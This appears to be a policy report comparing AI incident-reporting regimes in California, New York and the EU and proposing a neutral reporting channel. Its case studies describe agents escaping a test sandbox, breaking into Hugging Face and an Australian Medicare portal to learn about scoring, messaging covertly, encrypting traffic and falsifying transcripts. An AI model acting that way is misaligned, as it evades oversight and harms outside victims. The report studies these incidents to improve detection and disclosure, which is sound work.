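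According to IRMI, a publisher of guidance on insurance and risk, New York's system will also have to accept reports from "a member of the public", and its form must collect the same four pieces of information as California's. The wiki's summary lists essentially the same four kinds of incident, so the hospital's near miss would probably be out of scope here as well. New York's attorney general enforces the Act, which gives people no right to sue under it.

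The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which is due to publish annual reports from 2028. Unlike OES, this office exists specifically to oversee the law, and it can make rules. It could make a rule promising every outside reporter an acknowledgement, which would take little effort and which California's system does not promise.

### The European Union's separate routes

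The EU's AI Act has one set of duties for high-risk systems and another for the most powerful general-purpose models. High-risk systems include AI that screens job applicants or sorts emergency patients, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other event that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

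- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This threshold is far lower than California's, though it still excludes near misses. One seriously injured patient is enough to meet it, even if the AI system led to the injury only indirectly.

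Under Article 73, the company that sells a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authority that supervises such products. It has 15 days from learning of the incident, ten if somebody has died and two if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure. It must also investigate the incident. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, whereas SB 53 sets no deadline for OES to act. For AI in medical devices, existing device rules govern most incident reports, and Article 73 covers only those about fundamental rights.

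Deployers also have duties that begin before anyone is hurt. Under Article 26, a hospital that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk to health must stop using it and tell the supplier and the national authority without undue delay. If a serious incident has already happened, the hospital must tell the supplier first and then the authority. California provides a form the hospital can use to report but, unlike the EU, does not require it to.

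The EU's incident rule for high-risk AI systems has little practical effect yet, because the high-risk duties have been postponed. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes the amendments that postponed them, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

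The duties for general-purpose models took effect earlier, on 2 August 2025. The developer of a model with "systemic risk" must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

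A developer can report only what it knows about, and it may know nothing about a hospital's bookings. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models agree to make it easier for users and other outsiders to report serious incidents, which partly addresses this problem.

Article 85 also lets any person or organisation, including outsiders, complain directly to a national authority about a breach of the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision and handle it under its own procedures. However, the complaint must concern a breach, and a dangerous fault may not break any rule already in force.

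A company that builds a product on somebody else's general-purpose model can complain about the model's developer to the AI Office. The complaint must describe the facts, identify the rules involved and explain why the company thinks the developer broke them. The hospital's supplier can complain, but the hospital can't, since it only uses the agent. Developers must give companies like the supplier enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limits. If the developer knew that its model often reported failed tasks as complete and didn't tell the supplier, the supplier might have a good complaint.

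The EU's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The office may then request documents, test the model and, if necessary, restrict it or have it withdrawn. A hospital cannot issue an alert, and one hospital's booking errors would not justify one. The panel would have a stronger case if it knew of the same errors at hospitals in several countries, but someone would first have to collect those hospitals' reports.

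The AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025, mainly for people with a professional connection to a model's developer. It would therefore suit a contractor who tests models more than it would suit a hospital clerk. People can report suspected breaches anonymously and still receive updates and answer further questions, which anonymous reporting usually doesn't allow. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation at work.

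### What the hospital could expect

The table shows how each law applies to the near miss. In the last column, the agent sorts emergency patients instead of booking scans, because an ordinary booking agent is probably not a high-risk system.

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU now | EU from December 2027, if the agent sorts emergency patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the near miss in scope? | Almost certainly not | Probably not | Only if it involves a breach of a rule already in force | Yes, if there is a risk to health |
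| Who receives the report? | OES | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | The national authority | The supplier and the national authority |
| Must anyone tell the model's developer? | No | Unclear until the office makes its rules | No | No, though the supplier may |
| Must the hospital get an answer? | No | Unclear until the office makes its rules | The authority must follow its complaints procedure | The Act sets no deadline for one |

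The hospital should contact its supplier the same day, whatever the law requires. The supplier can search other customers' logs for the same fault and make the agent check each booking before reporting success. The hospital could also report the near miss through FLARE-AI.

### Whether a government should receive the reports

Governments can add enforcement to incident reporting. The EU, for example, can investigate a model and remove it from the market. California's powers are weaker. Its Attorney General can sue a large developer that hides an incident or fails to follow its own published safety framework, but SB 53 does not let the state shut down a dangerous model.

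Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom presented on 18 November, which would expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. After each shutdown, OES would have to investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The recommendations are not binding and need legislation to take effect.

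A legally required channel is also harder to lose by accident than one that depends on a contract. The CVE system depended on a contract, and its funding nearly ran out in 2025. California could still stop receiving reports under SB 53, however. OES may designate a federal reporting rule as an acceptable substitute if it is at least as strict, even if it does not require developers to tell California. Developers could then comply without reporting anything to the state. Federal law could also override SB 53 altogether.

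The main argument against a government recipient is fear of punishment. A developer that sends California a borderline case gives evidence to a state that can sue it. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the state would discover an incident it kept quiet about:

expected fine = 0.2 × $1 million = $200,000

A large developer might well pay the fine for not reporting an incident to avoid an investigation or a lost contract. A bigger fine would give it more reason to report, but only for incidents that clearly qualify. In less clear cases, the company's lawyers can argue that the catastrophic risk did not "materially" increase.

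The hospital has its own reason to hesitate before reporting, because California licenses hospitals and OES can pass a report to other state agencies. A manager who let an agent book scans without checks may prefer to settle the matter privately with the supplier. Patients who report to MedWatch, an older channel run by a regulator, seldom have to choose between reporting and settling privately.

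OES may also lack the expertise to understand the reports. It mostly deals with emergencies such as wildfires and earthquakes, and judging whether a model has deceived its developer takes different skills. CERT/CC, by contrast, had its own staff test the Time Bandit jailbreak when it received the report. The state is acquiring some expertise. Someone who helped write the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, now works at OES. Newsom's recommendations would also require licensed independent organisations to assess models and give regulators their unredacted findings. Those organisations could help OES judge difficult reports.

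*Trust but Verify* lists triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It also argues that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. These goals conflict if the staff is small. A wider definition of an incident would bring in more reports of near misses, but unless OES also hires people to read them, reports from the public will be the easiest to leave unopened.

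## Where the warnings went when AI agents reached outside systems in 2026

In several tests and training runs in 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. The owners needed to be warned, but the people best placed to warn them worked for the company running the agents and had not always noticed what the agents were doing.

Three kinds of delay can hold up such a warning. Detection delay is the time between an intrusion and somebody noticing it. Attribution delay is the time it then takes to work out whose agent was responsible. Notification delay is the time between somebody learning of an intrusion and telling the people it affects. For example, a shopkeeper who finds a broken window has detected the burglary but may wait weeks to learn who the burglar was, which is attribution delay. If the burglar's flatmate finds the stolen goods and tells nobody for a month, that month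 is notification delay.

### Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. It meant to keep them off the internet, but they found a way onto it, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many of the agents had been trying to cheat on tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

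#### Warning signs at OpenAI

OpenAI had seen parts of the problem well before the July attack. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the problem began in May, when agents started leaving one another messages on a server that supplied them with software packages. By 26 May, some had used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and agents going online without permission. More than six weeks before the attack, other agents used Hugging Face credentials left exposed online to create a repository on the site.

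On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. On-call staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the package server failed under the load. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it, and they shut it down.

On 6 July, OpenAI reported the weakness in the server to JFrog, which makes the software. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

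The report to JFrog took one day because software vulnerabilities have an obvious recipient. OpenAI's account of those days mentions no similar warning to outsiders about the agents' behavior. Even inside the company, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages. With hindsight, OpenAI accepts that some of these early signs could have led it to act sooner.

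#### What Hugging Face knew and whom it told

The attack began on a Saturday. Hugging Face's security systems produced signals during it, but nobody raised their urgency or connected them in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The security team cut the agents off on Monday 13 July. The last recorded action came about 58 hours after the agents first obtained confidential information from Hugging Face's servers.

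Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public on 16 July. The company had reported it to law enforcement and brought in outside forensic specialists. It was still checking whether the attacker had reached any partner's or customer's data, and it promised to contact those affected. It advised all its users to replace their access tokens, the codes that let programs into their accounts.

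Hugging Face could tell that the attacker was a system of AI agents, apparently built on software for security research, but it did not know which model they used. It suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. The attack came from a developer's own test.

The investigation was difficult partly because the agents had encrypted much of what they sent. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face as saying it used freely available AI models to decipher most of this material. The company had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because the files contained real attack commands.

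#### How the two companies matched their evidence

On 17 July, before either company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the breach, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached its data. Reuters reported instead that the companies did not speak about the breach until around 20 July. According to Paganini (2026), in *Reuters*, OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in the story but did not specify them.

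The alert that led to the answer came on 19 July. It concerned OpenAI's own network, where agents were still breaking into one system after another. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, when they had not yet seen any sign of a connection with Hugging Face.

The next day OpenAI examined files that the agents had stored in someone else's account on an outside service, and found that they included Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package server. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) infers from a talk by OpenAI that the company realised through this exchange that the two incidents were one. OpenAI announced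 its role on 21 July.

Hugging Face and OpenAI each held half of the evidence. The server's address in Hugging Face's records pointed to OpenAI, but it is unclear when the investigators found it or whether they could have recognised it on their own. OpenAI had the stolen credentials but did not look for them until its own network had problems.

The FBI, an outside body, had also received a report. According to the Reuters story, Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI knew about it well before OpenAI noticed anything. The FBI could not have compared this report with one from OpenAI, because OpenAI did not yet know about the attack.

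#### What METR could confirm

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

This is strong evidence that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, although OpenAI supplied the data. It does not test OpenAI's account of when staff noticed the attack or how they made the connection. Those questions were outside the agreed scope, and METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication.

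The investigators depended on OpenAI in other ways. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says that, except where it noted otherwise, the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that, when deciding on wording and redactions, it considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in again. This is a weakness, because investigators who need an invitation have a reason to be tactful.

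METR found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified some of the record by making it look as if they had run a different command. The changes it saw were small, but a developer that relies only on the agents' own transcripts could miss an intrusion.

#### The other organisations involved

On 9 July, the agents broke into an application that a customer of Modal Labs, a New York cloud company, was running on Modal's machines. They then launched the attack from it. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face named Modal in the accounts they published in late July. In a Reuters report on 28 July, 19 days after the break-in, Seetharaman, Satter and Cai revealed that the customer's application had been used. Modal's chief technology officer told Fortune (2026) that the security gap was in the customer's code, not in Modal's own systems.

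The same day, OpenAI (2026) added to its public notice that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack. OpenAI said it was notifying the services' owners directly but gave no dates, so outsiders can't calculate how long the owners waited to be told. There may be good reasons to leave a victim's name out of a public notice, but other customers who ran the same vulnerable application would have had no reason to check it.

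### The Australian Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

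Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament on 23 November. The agent got in between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after finding it during a review of billions of past agent runs. That review followed the revelations about Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

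At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address where the public can report security problems. Nobody read the message that day. The cybersecurity team found it at 2.12 p.m. on 11 September, during a daily check of the inbox, and began to verify the reported weakness on Monday 14 September. The news took nine days from the email to reach the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

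The email described a "security vulnerability" and an incident in which a model had used it to read internal files and create a small test file. The cybersecurity team reasonably began by checking whether the vulnerability was real. But a government also needs to tell ministers, and perhaps the police, when a foreign company's AI has broken into its systems. A clearer heading and a telephone call might have got the news to them sooner.

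Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He said it had since learned that it was better "to inform even with partial information".

A short notice in August that listed what OpenAI did not yet know would have been more useful than a fuller one in September. Services Australia did not need a complete explanation to start protecting the portal. It could have examined its own records from the night of the breach, which OpenAI could not see. Such records become harder to interpret or disappear over time. OpenAI's original reasoning for waiting has some merit, because a false alarm wastes an agency's time and a company that has to correct its account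 twice looks unreliable.

Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" by Services Australia if OpenAI had not sent the email notifying it.

The documents also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September, two weeks after the email. Three days later, Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had breached at least four Australian government websites. By the October hearing, the number was at least five, including both federal and state websites.

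Medicare was one of many cases. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. It was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing records dating back to November 2025. If the review finds an intrusion from that month, the detection delay alone will be almost a year.

### When an evaluator runs the agent

Two other incidents happened during tests by outside evaluators. In May, Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during tests run by the evaluator Irregular. Google confirmed this in September, after press reports. Between 25 and 28 July, an AI agent in runs at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, pressed an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has described incidents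 involving the institute and Irregular as separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

Google publicly confirmed the Gemini intrusions about four months after they happened. The three companies may have learned of them sooner, because Irregular or Google could have told them privately.

When an outside evaluator tests a model, either the evaluator or the developer could warn the owner of a system the model enters. The evaluator has the test logs, the developer understands the model, and the owner has its own records. Unless the contract between the evaluator and the developer specifies who must give the warning, each may expect the other to do it.

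The maintainer needed a different kind of warning. He could judge the code without knowing who wrote it, and refuse it if it looked harmful. But he could not tell from the messages alone whether they came from an impatient volunteer, a criminal or a government test. A notice from the institute would settle that and prompt him to recheck anything he had already accepted from the same source. It would be most useful within hours, before the code reached the project's users.

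### The delays compared

The table covers the two intrusions for which OpenAI's report and the Australian documents give the most complete timelines. The periods for Hugging Face overlap, so adding them would count some days twice.

| Delay | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Detection by the victim | About 2 days (11 to 13 July) | 84 days, and only because OpenAI sent an email |
| Detection by OpenAI | 9 days (11 to 20 July) | Up to 54 days (19 June to 12 August) |
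| Attribution | 7 days (13 to 20 July) | None, since OpenAI found the breach in its own agent's records |
| Notification of the victim by OpenAI | Same day | At least 29 days (12 August to 10 September) |
| From OpenAI's message to the staff who could act | None, since the companies were already in contact | About 36 hours |
| From OpenAI's message to the top of government | Does not apply | 9 days |
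| From the start of the intrusion to OpenAI's or the government's public statement | 10 days (11 to 21 July) | 97 days (19 June to 24 September) |

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it linked them to the attack, but took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. Part of the difference may be that Hugging Face had already discovered and announced the attack, so OpenAI gained little by waiting. Services Australia was unaware of what had happened, and OpenAI alone decided when to tell it.

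### Which delays a neutral recipient could have shortened

A neutral recipient would have had its best chance to help during the seven days it took to trace the agents at Hugging Face to their source. Hugging Face described agents that seemed to run on security-research software, and few companies were likely to be testing such agents on that scale. A recipient with contacts at each of them could have asked on 14 July whether any had lost control of a test. Coordinators already send notices to many software makers at once. The question would have been even easier to answer if it had included the address of the package server or the name of the storage account.

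By then Hugging Face had stopped the attack, so a faster answer would mainly have protected others. The agents went on attacking OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of its stores. OpenAI would probably have prevented this by stopping the tests on 14 July. A faster answer would also have let the owners of the outside accounts replace their credentials sooner.

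But the question might have failed. OpenAI had been treating the signs from late June and early July as a technical problem with a server, and a busy security team could have replied that it knew of nothing unusual. If the recipient had already held a report from OpenAI about the events of 5 July, it could have noticed that one company's agents had recently escaped onto the internet while another company was under attack from agents of unknown origin, and pressed harder. That would have required OpenAI to report the escape before it knew of any harm to Hugging Face.

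A recipient could also have helped with the analysis. Hugging Face lost the use of commercial AI models during its investigation because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. OpenAI later gave it access to less restricted models. A recipient that had arranged such access in advance could have started analyzing the files immediately.

In the Medicare case, the delay that needed shortening was the time OpenAI took to notify Services Australia. If OpenAI had told a neutral recipient on 12 August, and the recipient had taken two days to find the right person at the agency, the agency would have known on 14 August, 28 days before its staff read the email. Telling the recipient on 10 September would have saved much less time. A recipient with a direct contact could have avoided most of the 36 hours the email sat in the inbox and perhaps some of the days before senior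 officials heard. It could also have agreed a publication date with both sides.

It is uncertain whether OpenAI would have reported earlier to a neutral body. Kwon said the company was waiting for facts, and it could have done the same with any recipient. Fear of the consequences may also discourage companies in this position from reporting, since the Australian government is considering whether the breach broke the law. A neutral recipient could ease that fear by warning the agency about the weakness first and naming the company later. But the agency would have a strong claim to know who had been in its systems, and a promise to withhold the name for long would put the company's interests ahead of the agency's.

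A mandatory reporting rule would address the delay more directly. Australia is considering one for security incidents involving AI, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome the rule. Even then, the reporting period could start only once someone at the company had noticed the breach.

A neutral recipient can do least about detection. It could not have read the messages that agents began leaving on OpenAI's server in May, or the record of the Medicare breach among billions of other runs. It can help indirectly by telling other organisations what to look for. The attack on Hugging Face prompted OpenAI to search its old records, where it found the breach in Australia. If OpenAI had circulated a description of the agents' behaviour in early July, when it found them in control of its package server, other developers could have begun similar searches several weeks earlier.

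## Design of a neutral channel for AI hazards

An AI channel can borrow from several existing ones, but none has everything an outside finder needs.

| Channel | Host | Funder | Who may report | Protection for the reporter | Power to act | What it publishes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA | Mostly the FAA | People in aviation | Confidentiality, and usually no FAA fine or suspension | None; it sends alerts | De-identified reports and a monthly bulletin | Recipients can ignore an alert |
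| C3RS | NASA | The FRA | Staff of railways that have joined | Confidentiality, and no discipline or FRA penalty | None; a team at the railway recommends changes | De-identified reports | Railways can stay out |
| MedWatch | The FDA | Government and industry fees | Anyone | The FDA can keep the name from the manufacturer | Can order studies and new labels | Reports, with many gaps | The FDA also approved the products |
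| CERT/CC | Carnegie Mellon University | Mainly CISA | Anyone | A false name, but no legal protection | None; it sets a publication date | Notes on vulnerabilities | Small staff, and a remit limited to security |
| California (SB 53) | Office of Emergency Services | The state | Developers must, the public may | Exemption from public records requests | The Attorney General can sue large developers | Yearly totals from 2027 | Narrow definition, and no duty to read public reports |
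| EU AI Act | AI Office and national authorities | EU and national budgets | Some companies must, anyone may complain of a breach | Whistleblower law for people at work | Fines, and removal from the market | No routine sharing of lessons | Most near misses fall outside it |

FLARE-AI is not in the table because it forwards reports and leaves the casework to others.

Governments run every channel in the table that can fine, sue or give orders to a company, while NASA and CERT/CC can only ask for a repair. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for learning and accountability. For AI, a trusted recipient with a firm link to a regulator looks more promising than a single body for both.

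### Reporting yourself and reporting somebody else

Pilots who report to ASRS are usually describing their own mistakes. The FAA could punish them, so it can also promise not to. Outsiders who report an AI hazard are usually describing someone else's system, and most of the consequences they fear would come from a company.

| Outside finder | What a report could cost them | Who could remove the risk |
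|---|---|---|
| Researcher | A lawsuit or a closed account | Each developer, or a legislature |
| Deployer | A breach of contract, or complaints from its own customers | The supplier, or a legislature |
| Evaluator | A lost client, or a breach of a non-disclosure agreement | The client, or a legislature |
| Cloud provider | A breach of its customer's confidentiality | The customer, or a legislature |
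| User | A closed account, or exposure of a private conversation | The developer and the channel |
| Victim | Unwanted publicity | The channel |

A regulator's waiver would remove almost none of these risks. Most outside finders aren't afraid of the regulator, so a faithful copy of ASRS would do little to protect them.

The pilots' bargain is a better match for a developer or evaluator that discovers its own agent has broken into someone else's computers. But in a reader's comment under CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Justin Philip Flores doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after the escapes of summer 2026. He also notes that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft without any report, while the public learned of the escapes only when the companies chose to disclose them. This reliance on companies to disclose is a reason to distrust voluntary reporting, but it is also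 the best argument for some leniency, because the regulator would be forgiving violations it might never have found, as it does with pilots' small errors.

### Proposals since 2023

Participants in a 2023 workshop suggested an AI body like computer emergency response teams. According to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), it was unclear which behaviour would count as an incident, why companies would take part, and how they could report accurately while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy.

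FAS, an American science-policy organisation, proposed a voluntary national AI Incident Reporting Hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo by the advocacy group ARI, fills in some of the details. Anyone filing a report could give their name to the hub's staff and nobody else. Most fields on the form would be optional, which would save companies time and ease their fear of leaks. ARI argues that existing databases lack legal guarantees of confidentiality and so mostly hold incidents the press has already covered.

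*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives a different reason for collecting reports: a government needs data to judge whether a rule is worth its cost.

The most developed industry proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other companies published a draft on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites ASRS as a model and explains that companies now investigate incidents privately, so others do not learn from them. SAFE would take confidential reports of security incidents and near misses, notify affected organisations and publish reusable tests and advice. No single company would control its findings.

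GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by Zaheed Kara, responds to failures of mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but EU law did not require an independent investigation or make developers share the lessons. Kara would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. He also wants independent investigations of serious cases, better ways to trace an agent to its operator, and trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

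The American government moved in the same direction in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House told developers to disclose incidents immediately and assigned an official to design a process for doing so. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate advanced agents (summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*). The agencies ask companies to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, and to share near misses with NIST and the NSA.

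Later that month Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for sharing reports of failures and near misses across borders. He wanted to supplement safety information that comes largely from developers, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Finland and Norway said expert talks would follow, but nobody set a timetable.

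These proposals all describe near misses as valuable, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI. But most of the proposals are designed for companies reporting on their own systems, so the hospital clerk who discovers 12 missing scans would still have to work out where to report them.

### Host

The host could be a government agency, an industry alliance or a university centre. NIST has technical staff and does not regulate AI companies, so the FAS proposal is reasonable. But NIST now collects these reports alongside the NSA, an intelligence agency, as part of a White House programme, so a researcher in Brazil might hesitate to report an unrepaired flaw there.

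An alliance would have the engineers and the contacts. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official who wrote the CircleID article, supports SAFE but notes that its draft has no equivalent of NASA. Participating organisations would form SAFE's core, and governments would attend only as "non-controlling observers". He warns that whoever runs the pilot phase will decide what counts as an incident, and that later members will find those decisions hard to change.

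*Beyond Training* (2026), drawing on work by Chatzipanagiotis, argues for keeping operators, regulators and investigators separate, as aviation does. Without that separation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

A university centre with a charter set by law is the best of the three options. The quickest way to start would be to set up a safety desk beside CERT/CC, whose staff already test jailbreaks and receive some reports through FLARE-AI. The desk would need to hire people who understand hospitals, schools and banks, since many AI hazards are not security problems.

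### Funding

The channel should have at least two sources of money and be able to operate for at least a year after losing any one of them. One source could be a government grant lasting several years. Another could be a levy on large developers, which a public body would collect at a rate fixed by law.

A developer's levy should not depend on how many reports people file about it, because paying per report would give it a reason to discourage them. Developers also should not negotiate the channel's performance targets in exchange for their money, as drug companies do with the FDA. A reserve covering a year's costs would protect the channel from a funding lapse like the one that nearly stopped the CVE system in 2025.

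### Scope

The channel should accept hazards, near misses, incidents and vulnerabilities from anyone, and have its own staff classify them. The October guidance shows how difficult classification can be. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. If an attacker hid instructions in a web page and the agent obeyed them, the agencies treat the action as instructed and do not count the attack as the primary cause of a control incident. A clerk who sees a wrong booking cannot tell whether the agent was following hidden instructions, though an engineer with full logs may be able to.

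Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programmes that the FAA runs for different groups of aviation workers, while MedWatch has one system with several forms. The MedWatch approach suits AI better because a cloud engineer and a clerk need to be asked different questions, but one analyst should see both reports if they have noticed the same fault.

Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures as an open problem. In practice, a coordinator should open one case for each flaw and attach every event to it. If the same agent loses bookings at 30 hospitals, that is one case with 30 events, and the public record should give both numbers.

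### Anonymity

Reporters should be able to give their names only to the channel's staff, as ARI suggests, or stay anonymous and answer questions through a private mailbox. NASA keeps a reporter's name only briefly after processing a report. An AI channel should keep contact details until the case closes, because the person who found the hazard may be the only one who can check whether a repair works in her setting. A court could demand the name in the meantime, so the channel's files need legal protection from the start.

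Removing a name may not hide the reporter. If a supplier has three hospital customers and one complains, the supplier has a one-in-three chance of guessing which one, even without looking at its logs. Staff should warn the hospital of this before they contact the supplier, and let the hospital decide whether to proceed.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends that standard reports avoid free text and use broad categories, each containing enough cases to hide any one reporter. The public database should follow this advice, but intake should accept free text because analysts learn how a failure happened from the finder's own account. Analysts should read the full account and publish a shorter version in their own words.

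### Legal protection

An outside finder mainly needs protection from companies. The simplest measure would be a law making any contract term unenforceable if it stops someone from reporting an AI hazard to the channel. This would protect evaluators bound by non-disclosure agreements, deployers bound by their suppliers' terms and cloud providers that have promised confidentiality. The law should cover only the disclosure of information needed to understand the hazard, so that nobody could use a report as an excuse to release a client's whole archive.

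Researchers also need a safe harbour for good-faith testing. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) pairs this protection with standard rules for how researchers should behave.

Until a legislature acts, large customers can write some of this into their contracts. A hospital group or government department could refuse to buy an agent unless the supplier allows reports to the channel. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop wanted stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. Buyers may therefore soon be renegotiating these clauses anyway.

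Developers that report on themselves have a different worry, which is that their reports could be used against them in court. Hoefer notes that a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to establish. The October guidance does not mention legal privilege, so the lawyers writing in National Law Review advise companies to have counsel direct investigations where appropriate. A company that follows this advice may learn from an incident without sharing what it found.

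A fair compromise would keep the report itself out of court but let anyone prove the underlying facts with other evidence. A developer that promptly reported a near miss and warned everyone involved could also escape a penalty for it, though people it had harmed could still sue. Such leniency seems compatible with compulsory reporting, since *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites a 2014 EU aviation regulation that combines mandatory reports with de-identification and non-punitive treatment of the reporter.

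### Notice to everyone affected

People whose systems or data an agent has reached should be told first, even if the facts are incomplete. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic did not notice for 72 days and told the department in early October. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of a security company, says such delays matter because many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. A victim that first hears of an intrusion on day 84, as Australia did, would have six days left to save the evidence.

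The same article criticizes the October guidance for addressing companies that train or test agents, although none of the victims listed in the article were doing either when the agents reached them. The guidance tells those companies to notify victims, but a company still has to find the right person to notify. A neutral channel could keep a tested list of emergency contacts at developers, cloud providers and government agencies, and telephone them when an email goes unanswered.

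If an attacker could exploit a flaw, the channel should first notify the companies that can fix it, but it has little reason to delay telling deployers about hazards that involve no attacker.

### Deadlines and publication

The deadlines below are based on CERT/CC's limit of roughly two weeks for a reply and its default of 45 days before publication. All of them are counted from when the channel first notifies the developer.

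| | Flaw an attacker could use | Hazard with no attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Who hears first | Victims, and companies that can repair it | Victims, developers and known deployers |
| Developer's answer due | Day 14 | Day 14 |
| Public precautions | When they no longer reveal the method | Within a week |
| Full publication | Day 45, with extensions for stated reasons | Day 45 |

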